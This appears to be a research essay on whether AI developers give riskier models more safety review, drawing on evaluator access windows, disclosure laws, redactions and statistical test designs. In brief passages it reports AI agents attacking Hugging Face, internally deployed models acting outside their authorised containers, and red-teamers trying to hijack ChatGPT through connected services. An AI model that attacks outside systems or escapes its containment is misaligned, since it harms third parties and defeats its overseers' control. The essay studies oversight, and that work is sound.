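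The EU code creates a different imbalance. A company that signs it doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The record would then be most complete for the models that add the most risk, and companies could choose what to publish about the rest. If they volunteered only their longest reviews of the safer models, the low tier would appear to get more scrutiny, as in the third row of the invented table. The rule has the opposite effect on the amount of documentation, because riskier models will tend to have more published pages, as the code requires, even if the company reviewed every model equally closely.

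New rules can also make a company's behaviour appear to change when only its disclosure has. For example, a developer might review ten models a year, five for 5 days each and five for 15. If it publishes only the long reviews in 2025 and a law makes it publish them all in 2026, its average review will appear to fall from 15 days to 10. A law that revealed long reviews of unpopular or obscure models would make the average appear to rise. Comparing documents from before and after January 2026 is therefore risky, and comparing incidents from before and after January 2027 will be too, because New York's 72-hour deadline may reveal more of them. New York's law will probably change public documents less, since the largest companies will already be producing similar ones for California.

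The usefulness of the Californian documents will depend on choices the state is still making, including, according to Ziosi and colleagues, which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports. Companies may also spread the material across several documents. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic writes that it uses separate documents to handle legal duties that differ from the report's scope, and that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as any particular law defines it. An outsider who counted only the risk report or only the legal filing would miss part of the record.

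None of these rules guarantees that an outsider tested the model. NPR reports that no law requires outside evaluations, and that the EU's AI Act only recommends them for large developers.

### What evaluators may tell

METR's early work shows why a mention of an outside tester shouldn't always count as outside review. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It later explained that it had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and that nobody formally expected its findings to inform deployment decisions. It couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version. METR described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations and asked people not to call it an audit.

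Recording GPT-4 as having had an outside evaluation would be accurate, but it would group METR's test with later ones that had better access and more freedom to publish. If METR had found something alarming, the public would have learned of it only with OpenAI's agreement. The absence of published warnings from outside testers is therefore weak evidence that they found nothing alarming.

The terms have since improved. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, a non-disclosure agreement still let Anthropic check the review before publication, mainly to redact sensitive information. METR discloses that Anthropic could also veto publication, but that it made no redactions. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that the review was under way. This made a veto visible, because people would have asked why METR had announced a review and then published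 nothing. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

An unused veto could still have made METR more cautious, but the published review is critical enough to suggest the effect was small. The review also shows what outsiders miss. Anthropic had based its conclusion about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and wrote that none of them believed Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Five had at first given answers suggesting it might. Anthropic followed up with them, and METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR also saw the survey form, on which the least worrying answer was a chance below 50% that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have ticked the same box.

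METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

METR had more freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) explains that it wrote a private report for each company, and that the companies then decided which of their non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control. In the public version, METR states that, except where noted, none of the information it redacted was important to its conclusions. This statement would be a useful model for other evaluators because it gives readers some idea of how much they are missing.

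These changes make it hard to study outside review over time. METR might publish more criticism in 2026 than in 2023 because the companies behaved worse, because METR had better access, or because its contracts allowed it to say more. Counting critical findings per year would not separate these explanations.

An evaluator's silence is equally hard to interpret. METR (2026) writes that only the researchers involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing and when, and that they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. Staff also learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because doing so for some models would reveal which others it can access. The policy makes sense, but it means that the absence of a METR report on GPT-6 Astra doesn't show that METR had no access to it.

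METR's staff must avoid sweeping comparisons of companies based on private information, except in official communications. This restricts the people best placed to say which developer reviews its models more closely.

A disclosure standard can reveal some of what contracts and system cards leave out. SecureBio's disclosure under AEF-1 fills a gap in the record of how long testers had access to GPT-6 Astra. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days, but SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. Apollo had three days, so the two known access windows for OpenAI's first Critical model are both very short. Only UK AISI and Irregular might have had much longer.

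The standard introduces a small bias of its own, because evaluators adopt it voluntarily. If one developer works with organisations that publish their testing time and another works with organisations that don't, the first will have a list of embarrassingly short testing windows and the second will have blanks. Treating the blanks as neutral would reward the more secretive arrangement, so it would be fairer to leave the second developer unranked.

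The terms evaluators work under partly depend on who has more bargaining power. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies can almost dictate terms. If so, the developers that most need outside criticism can also offer the most restrictive contracts, and their published records will contain the least outside criticism.

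### Redactions, corrections and leaks

Redaction probably makes reviews of dangerous models look less thorough than they were. Anthropic's February 2026 policy lets it remove material from a Risk Report to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. The public safety reason applies mainly to dangerous models, since describing how a harmless model failed a test wouldn't help anyone cause harm. Suppose reviewers write 100 pages on each of two models, and the company removes 5 pages about the harmless one and 30 about the dangerous one. An outsider would see 95 pages on the harmless model and 70 on the dangerous one, so the dangerous model would seem to have had the lighter review.

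Removed passages bias the count less if the developer marks them. Anthropic took a whole appendix out of the February report but left its number in the table of contents, so readers know something is missing. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview attributes its redactions to the risk of misuse and to commercial secrets whose publication would bring too little public benefit. Technical employees could read the removed text, and Anthropic planned to show it to some outside reviewers, who would comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. METR had similar access in its earlier review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, when it saw five passages that the public version left out.

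Published text can also change. On 7 April, Anthropic wrote in the update that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". In the version revised on 10 April, it claimed only a path to significant improvement on "at least the alignment failure modes we have identified" in the model. An outsider who downloaded the document on 7 April would describe Anthropic as more confident than one who downloaded the revised version.

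Leaks give outsiders more information, but they can also change the interval an outsider is trying to measure. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* (2026) reports that a leak involving a content management system forced Anthropic to confirm the model's existence earlier than planned, and that the company moved the official announcement up to 7 April. The 42 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its system card may therefore be fewer than Anthropic intended. If so, the gap partly reflects the timing of the leak. Leaks are more likely to shift the dates of models that journalists care about, which are often the most dangerous ones.

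Sometimes a company learns of a problem from a tip before the public does. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. This route to the models stayed open for several weeks. Outsiders who relied on the August risk report learned of the incident about four months after Anthropic did.

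Direct questions don't always fill the gaps in disclosure. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic about several security incidents in August. In his reply to the company's answers, Casar (2026) complained that it had not released the logs he requested or addressed his question about how often its internally deployed models acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. Casar is a critic, so his overall verdict that the response was insufficient deserves some caution. His complaint about the missing figure is more specific, and outsiders would need that figure to judge how well Anthropic's internal reviews work.

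### Should the February report have covered Mythos Preview?

Anthropic published its first Risk Report on 24 February 2026, the day it gave employees access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it had considered all its models, "including those we run only internally", but it focused most of the report's analysis on Claude Opus 4.6, which it called its most capable model. Six weeks later, in the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the new model as its most capable.

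Under the policy, a Risk Report had to cover an internal model only if Anthropic determined that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. A model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research always met this condition. Anthropic could therefore leave out Mythos Preview if it had not yet made that determination, which is plausible because the model's 24-hour review ended on the same day. But Anthropic already suspected that the model was unusually capable, and it could easily have added a sentence saying that a more capable model was entering internal use. The report probably met the letter of the policy but gave readers an outdated picture of the company's most capable system.

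*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the 30-day rule for updates on internal models. The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model is in scope, meaning that a Risk Report would have to cover it. If it made that determination for Mythos on 24 February, the deadline was about 25 March. It published its updated risk analysis on 7 April, so it complied with the rule only if it made the determination on or after about 9 March or decided that Mythos was out of scope.

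The author thinks it is unclear whether Anthropic broke this rule, mainly because the policy didn't define "significant". Anthropic judged the risk of misaligned actions to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". If "significant" describes the increase in risk, Mythos Preview could easily qualify. If it describes the absolute level of risk, the model probably doesn't. An analysis by Claude Opus 4.6, which the author reproduces and partly disagrees with, favours the stricter reading and quotes Anthropic as admitting that it "was not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed the model internally. That admission helps Anthropic's case on the deadline, because a company can't determine a level of risk it isn't aware of. It also suggests that the review before internal use missed something important.

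The policy set no deadline for deciding whether a model was in scope. A developer with the same rule could use a model for three months, decide in the fourth that it was in scope, publish 30 days later and still comply.

The author considers a different breach more likely. Anthropic also had to update its risk analysis when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic cited this rule in the system card when it released Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April, but some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If a limited release to about 40 additional organisations counts as public deployment, it is hard to see why an earlier limited release to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Apple doesn't.

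Anthropic could answer that "public" means available to the general public. On that reading, neither release triggered the rule, and the company published its update earlier than required. This is closer to the word's ordinary meaning, but it fits badly with Anthropic's own explanation in the system card. It would also mean that the policy had no rule for a model that dozens of outside organisations could use, unless Anthropic judged it in scope as an internal model. The author therefore has a strong argument that Anthropic was inconsistent, though the policy's vague wording makes a breach hard to prove. The author also thinks the dispute matters little for catastrophic risk, except as evidence of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklists.

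Anthropic doesn't address whether it broke the rule in its log of policy changes, but it did change the relevant text. Version 3.1, effective 2 April, changed the comparison from public models to models covered by a previous Risk Report. For version 3.3, effective 26 May, Anthropic wrote that it had refined its approach to updates on individual models between reports. These edits may well have come from the confusion over Mythos Preview, but they aren't an admission that the company broke the old rule. A fuller account would fit most naturally in the August Risk Report. The change to February's risk rating that The Next Web describes concerned a separate omission, about the human feedback platforms.

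For 42 days, anyone relying on the official record would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was the most dangerous model Anthropic was running. An outsider who compared the company's reviews in March would have ranked the wrong model highest, and one who did so in May could have ranked the models correctly without noticing that the earlier record was misleading. To prevent this, for every fact about a review, outsiders should record both when the event happened and when the public could first have known about it.

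## A test on public data, step by step

Even if an outsider had a fair ranking of releases by stakes, traces that tracked review closely and no missing cases, review could rise with stakes for some other reason, such as stricter rules for all of a developer's newer models. An outsider can't hold those other causes constant, but can compare releases for which they are roughly equal and set the rules of the test before seeing the results.

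### The procedure

1. Decide what counts as a release, and list the cases by a rule. A release happens on the first day anyone outside the developer can use the model for something other than testing it. OpenAI therefore released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, when selected partners got the preview, and the general launch on 9 July was a second release of the same model. The list should come from a source the outsider doesn't control, so that awkward cases can't drop out unnoticed.
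2. Rank the cases by stakes before collecting anything about the reviews, using only what was known before each review began, and save the ranking with a date. A second person should then code the reviews without seeing it. METR has a similar worry about its own risk forecasts. It thinks they should ideally be defined by inputs, such as elapsed time or computing power, because defining them by the resulting capabilities is circular.
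3. Code the four traces (duration, outside testing, sign-off and documentation) in the same way for every release.
4. Record why each missing value is missing. If no outsider tested the model, the access window is zero days. If the window is not stated, it is an unknown number with a lowest and a highest plausible value. If an earlier review covers the release, it belongs in a separate group of updates.
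5. Compare releases by the same developer and, for outside testing, with the same evaluator.
6. Write down in advance which result would count against scaling.

Here is how the coding would look for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Trace | What to enter | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Days from first internal use to release | Not stated |
| Outside testing | Days each evaluator had, and the kind of access | METR: days not stated; final version, version without refusals, unedited reasoning |
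| Sign-off | Answers to the five questions about the rules in force that day | One required consent, with an advisory safety group |
| Documentation | For each test that recurs across cards: method, number of cases, standard for comparison, uncertainty | Joint card with Terra and Luna, so one observation for three models |

METR lists everything OpenAI gave it for Sol, including a setup guide for outside assessors, but gives no dates. Sol should still stay in the data because it is one of the few High models METR has tested.

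In the sixth step, the outsider needs to choose the smallest difference that counts as closer review, say five extra working days. After collecting the data, the outsider estimates a plausible range for the true difference between the tiers. The result supports scaling if the whole range is above five days, and counts against it if the whole range is below five, such as −2 to +3. A range from −10 to +20 leaves the question open. Without such a rule, a sceptic can present an inconclusive result as evidence of no scaling, and a developer can present one extra day as proof that it takes dangerous models more seriously.

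### The regression

With enough releases, an outsider could put several developers into one calculation. A regression finds the numbers that best fit an equation to the data. For this question the equation could be:

D = A + P + β × S + γ × U + e

- D is the amount of review one release got, such as the days METR had with it.
- A is the developer effect, a separate number for each company. It absorbs lasting differences, so a company that is always slow doesn't look careful merely because it also makes the riskiest models.
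- P is the date effect, a separate number for each period, such as a half-year. It absorbs changes that affect every company at once, such as a new law.
- S is the stakes rank from the second step, and β is the number of extra days that go with one more step of stakes. The test is about β.
- U is 1 for a small update and 0 for a new model, so γ is the usual difference between the two. It should be negative.
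- e is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, such as a tester's illness or a postponed launch.

An invented example shows why the date effect matters. Two developers each release one new model in 2025 and one in 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer P | Low stakes, 10 days | High stakes, 20 days |
| Developer Q | Low stakes, 20 days | Low stakes, 30 days |

Developer P's riskier model got ten extra days of review, but Q's reviews also grew by ten days, and Q's models were no riskier than before. The regression therefore attributes the ten days to the date and estimates β as zero. With P's data alone, the extra time would look like a response to risk. If Q had stayed at 20 days, β would be ten.

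Four releases are too few for this calculation, though. The equation has four unknowns (one for each developer, one for the shift between years, and β), so it fits the four data points exactly and leaves no error from which to estimate how much chance contributed.

The date effect also assumes that a change affects every company equally. OpenAI says it tightened its requirements after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and there is no reason to think Anthropic tightened its own by the same number of days. An outsider could give each developer its own date effects, but the estimate of β would then depend entirely on releases with different stakes from the same developer in the same period, and there are very few of those.

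The equation also assumes that each step up in stakes adds the same number of days. To look for jumps at a threshold, the outsider would replace S with a separate marker for each tier.

### METR's windows at OpenAI

METR's access windows at OpenAI are the best public series for a small test because one evaluator did similar work for one developer several times. METR lists nine reports on OpenAI models. Four cover models released in 2025, and all four have a stated access window.

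| Release | Date in 2025 | METR's window | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February | 7 days | Below High |
| o3, with o4-mini | 16 April | 15 days | Below High |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 21 days | High in biology |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 14 days | High in biology (assumed) |

The lower tier is well documented. OpenAI (2025) gives the 7 days in its system card for GPT-4.5 and rates the model medium risk overall. OpenAI's card for o3 gives the 15 days and reports that the Safety Advisory Group found neither o3 nor o4-mini High in any category. The two ratings come from different versions of OpenAI's framework. o3 was the first launch under the current version, which doesn't track persuasion, a category that GPT-4.5's rating covered.

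The higher tier is less certain. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence, mainly to prepare for later updates that might be more capable. The 21-day figure comes from miclchen's quotation of METR. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High in cybersecurity, so it belongs in the higher tier only if it kept GPT-5's biology rating. The example assumes it did, which fits OpenAI's reason for the rating.

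The High models had 17.5 days on average and the others 11, which looks like scaling. To see how easily chance could produce this, suppose the tier had no influence on the window. Then any two of the four releases could equally well have been the High ones. There are six ways to choose two:

| Pair in the higher tier | Total days |
|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-5 | 36 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (the real pair) | 35 |
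| o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 29 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | 28 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | 22 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 21 |

Two of the six pairs have at least 35 days, so a pair picked at random would do this well a third of the time. METR wrote that its work on o3 took three weeks. With 21 days for o3, three pairs reach 35 days, and that probability rises to one half.

No result from four releases could have been convincing. Even if both High models had far longer windows than the other two, chance alone would produce that ordering one time in six. Researchers often ask for one in twenty or less, which takes at least three releases in each tier. There are 20 ways to choose three releases from six, so with three in each tier, every High model must have a longer window than every other model. If a single model is out of place by one position, the probability doubles to one in ten.

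Adding the two obvious candidates would not fix the test. METR had o1-preview, which was presumably also below High, for six days in 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol was High, but the length of its window is unknown. Adding both would give three releases per tier, but the result would be one in ten at best, because o3 had a longer window than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A short window for Sol would make it worse.

### What four windows hide

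METR's dated record of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max supports several counts of how long the testing took. METR got an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second was final, and the next day that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR calls this two weeks, but the report came ten days after first access, seven after METR got the final checkpoint and two after the bug notice. METR collected most of its published results after that notice. If this model's review is counted as two days instead of 14, the High models average 11.5 days and the others 11, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance half the time.

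A worse problem is that both lower-tier models came out in the first half of 2025 and both High ones in the second half. A regression with half-year date effects could not separate the effect of tier from that of date, because the two would be the same variable. METR may simply have arranged longer visits as its relationship with OpenAI developed.

The tier may also be the wrong one for METR, which wasn't testing biology, the only category in which GPT-5 was High. OpenAI therefore had no obvious reason to give METR more time because of that rating. SecureBio's time with the two models would be a better measure, but it isn't stated for either. GPT-5's card labels the two versions that SecureBio tested as 13 July and 26 July. If those dates mark when OpenAI produced the versions, SecureBio had the later one for at most 12 days before release. SecureBio also found GPT-5 about as capable as o3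 in biology, even though the two models are in different tiers.

An outsider might therefore prefer to rank the four models by METR's own measure, the 50% time horizon. It was about 30 minutes for GPT-4.5, an hour and a half for o3, 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 2 hours 40 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The windows follow the same order, except that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter one than o3 or GPT-5. Nine of the 24 possible orders of four windows match the ranking at least this well. The time horizons also come from the testing itself, so using them to rank the models breaks the rule about fixing stakes first.

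A third ranking, by how much each release added, fits perfectly. GPT-4.5 ranks lowest because OpenAI wrote that it introduced no new frontier capabilities, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ranks second lowest because METR called it a low-risk incremental improvement. An outsider could argue that GPT-5 added more than o3 did, and the windows would then rise in order of stakes, from 7 days to 14, 15 and 21. The probability of a perfect match by chance is 1 in 24, or about 4.2%, which is below the usual 5% threshold.

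But this outsider tried three rankings and kept the one that worked, and it is much easier to argue that GPT-5 belongs above o3 after seeing which had the longer window. The added-risk ranking may well be the most sensible of the three, but to use it as evidence, the outsider would have to write it down now and test it on OpenAI's next releases.

### UK AISI's windows at Anthropic

UK AISI's testing windows at Anthropic point the other way: under a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 days for Opus 4.5 and 3 working days for Opus 4.6. If Anthropic placed all three in the same tier, tier can't explain the differences, and the regression could not estimate β from these releases. Reporting "no relation between tier and testing time" would then be misleading, because the comparison could not have found one.

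Ranking the three releases by capability gives a different answer. If each model was more capable than the one before, the most capable had the least time. Critics fear this pattern, but three releases are even weaker evidence than four. Three of the six possible orders of the windows run against the capability ranking at least as strongly as the real one. Even windows that shrank with every release would occur by chance one time in six.

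The two series are better reported separately, each with its own odds. A pooled result would depend mostly on how the outsider chose to equate METR's three weeks on autonomy with UK AISI's three working days, and it would hide that the two series lean in opposite directions.

### Sibling models

A stronger design compares models that one developer releases on the same day. They share a launch calendar, a framework version, a competitive situation and mostly the same staff, so the release date can't explain a difference between them. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol come close to this. Their joint card removes two of the traces, but outside testers could still have had the two models for different lengths of time, and the card's entries on each test could be more detailed for one model than for the other.

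The arithmetic is also simpler. If stakes had no influence, the riskier sibling would get the longer review in about half of all pairs, leaving ties aside. With five pairs, it would get the longer review in all of them only 1 time in 32. With eight pairs, the outsider can allow one exception, since seven or more out of eight would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time.

Comparisons between sibling models can mislead. METR tested o3 and o4-mini in the same 15 days, so the pair counts as a tie however METR's staff divided their time between them. Testers may also skip a smaller model because they expect its larger sibling to be more dangerous. That is a reasonable use of limited time, but the record would show zero days for the smaller model, which exaggerates how differently the developer treated the two.

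The larger sibling is also not always the riskier one. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking, and with hints it was the first model to solve one of the harder scenarios. OpenAI judged that neither came near its threshold for High, but an outsider who ranked them by size would still have got the order wrong on that test. This is another reason to rank siblings by their predecessors' results in the relevant category.

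### Just below and just above a threshold

Another design compares releases just above and just below a threshold in a developer's safety framework. Two models near the threshold may be almost equally dangerous, but the framework imposes new duties only on the one above it. If that model gets much more review, the rule is the likely cause. OpenAI's releases include three such pairs.

| Threshold | Below | Above | Main difficulty |
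|---|---|---|---|
| High in biology, 2025 | o3 | ChatGPT Agent | ChatGPT Agent was a new kind of product |
| High in cybersecurity, coding models | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | High was a precaution |
| High in cybersecurity, general models | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.3-Codex had already brought in the safeguards |

OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and activated the safeguards that go with that rating. ChatGPT Agent also launched with its own web browser, a terminal and connections to users' accounts, and OpenAI added protections for those too. If its review took longer than o3's, the reason could be the biology rating or the new features. The comparison between the general-purpose models, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking, has less of this problem. OpenAI used conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking to estimate how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would break its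 content policies, so readers can compare the two models on some of the same tests.

Outside testing time can't be compared for any of the three pairs, because METR's list has no report on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4. UK AISI tested both o3 and ChatGPT Agent, but miclchen's compilation doesn't give a testing window for either. Documentation is easier to compare. Free Systems covers o3, GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, though not ChatGPT Agent, so a researcher could code most of the system cards with one set of rules.

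An outsider should also compare GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5.2 Thinking. The threshold should have no effect there, because both models came out before OpenAI applied the High cyber safeguards to any general-purpose model. If documentation grew as much between those two as between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the threshold probably wasn't the reason for the later growth.

Developers can often tell when their models are nearing a threshold, which can distort the result in either direction. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it expected its models to reach High in cybersecurity soon. If it started reviewing more closely then, the jump at the threshold would understate the real change. A developer that wanted to avoid the extra duties could instead judge one model after another to be just below the threshold. A long run of such judgements would be a reason to look at the test results behind each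 one.

This design can only detect a jump in scrutiny from one risk tier to the next. It would miss a developer that reviewed each more capable model a little more closely, whatever its tier.

### What auditors' time sheets showed

A similar question arises in accounting, where auditors check companies' accounts and a risky client can expose them to lawsuits. Bell, Landsman and Shackelford (2001), in *Auditors' Perceived Business Risk and Audit Fees*, asked whether auditors or their clients bear the expected cost of such lawsuits. They predicted that auditors would charge riskier clients more per hour and also spend more hours on them. They used a large international accounting firm's confidential survey data on 422 audits to examine the two effects separately. High risk increased the number of hours but not the fee per hour.

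The total fee alone could not have shown this. Suppose one client pays $100,000 and a riskier client of the same size pays $130,000. The auditor may have worked 1,300 hours instead of 1,000 at $100 an hour, or worked the same 1,000 hours and charged $130 an hour. Only the extra hours would mean closer scrutiny. The number of days between two public dates is ambiguous in the same way, and only the time sheets can resolve it.

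The study is good evidence that outsiders could measure whether review increases with risk if a company opened its records, but poor evidence that AI developers review riskier releases more closely. An auditor can bill a client for extra hours, whereas an AI developer pays for its own testing and loses sales while it tests. The study also relied on the auditors' own perceptions of risk. An auditor who ran into trouble halfway through might have worked longer and rated the client riskier because of it, much as the risk tier a developer assigns to a release depends on how hard it looked for problems.

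Cho, Ki and Kwon (2017) used accruals quality, a measure that depends less on the auditor's opinion. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet turned into cash, and their quality is usually estimated from the client's accounts. The study found that auditors spent more hours on clients with low accruals quality and charged them more. The largest four firms responded mainly to uncertainty in the client's business, while smaller firms responded mainly to the client's accounting choices and errors. Two reviewers can therefore both put more effort into riskier clients but disagree about which clients are riskier, which is a good reason to compare an evaluator only with itself.

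### Figures to ask for

Outsiders don't need the contents of a review to test whether it scales. Three figures for each model would do most of the work.

| Figure | What it would add | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent examining the model, split by team and seniority | Separates testing from waiting | Automation replaces hours with computing |
| A dated log of the review | Lets outsiders choose the same start and end for every model | Shows when things happened, not how much work they took |
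| Problems that reviewers raised, and changes the developer made before release | Shows whether the review had consequences | A worse model produces more problems |

OpenAI has already published something like the first figure. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, or around 12 hours each. We can't use this number to tell whether riskier models get more testing until OpenAI publishes it for other models on the same basis. It should also include the company's own staff and leave out time spent building safeguards rather than attacking them. The split by seniority matters because total hours can stay level while experienced people take over work from junior ones. The computing used for tests should appear beside the hours, because a count of people's time would miss automated tests such as the nearly one million conversations Microsoft's red team ran with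 GPT-5.

METR's record for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good template for the log. It covers ten days in eight entries and contains no trade secrets. A developer would need to add the dates of first internal use, approval and release.

OpenAI has also published an example of the third figure. Before GPT-5's release, two outside groups spent two weeks trying to hijack ChatGPT through its connections to other services. They reported 47 findings, of which OpenAI counted ten as notable. It changed its safeguards before the launch to address some of them and planned further work on the rest. The entry would be complete if OpenAI had also stated how many of the ten it had fixed by release day.

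Companies may object that even these numbers would help competitors, and outsiders could not check them. An auditor could address both problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent organisations verify developers' safety and security claims with deep, secure access to non-public information. Such an auditor could compare the time sheets with a ranking that an outsider had fixed in advance, then publish only whether the riskier models had received more hours and how many models were compared. The auditor would still need at least three models in each tier.
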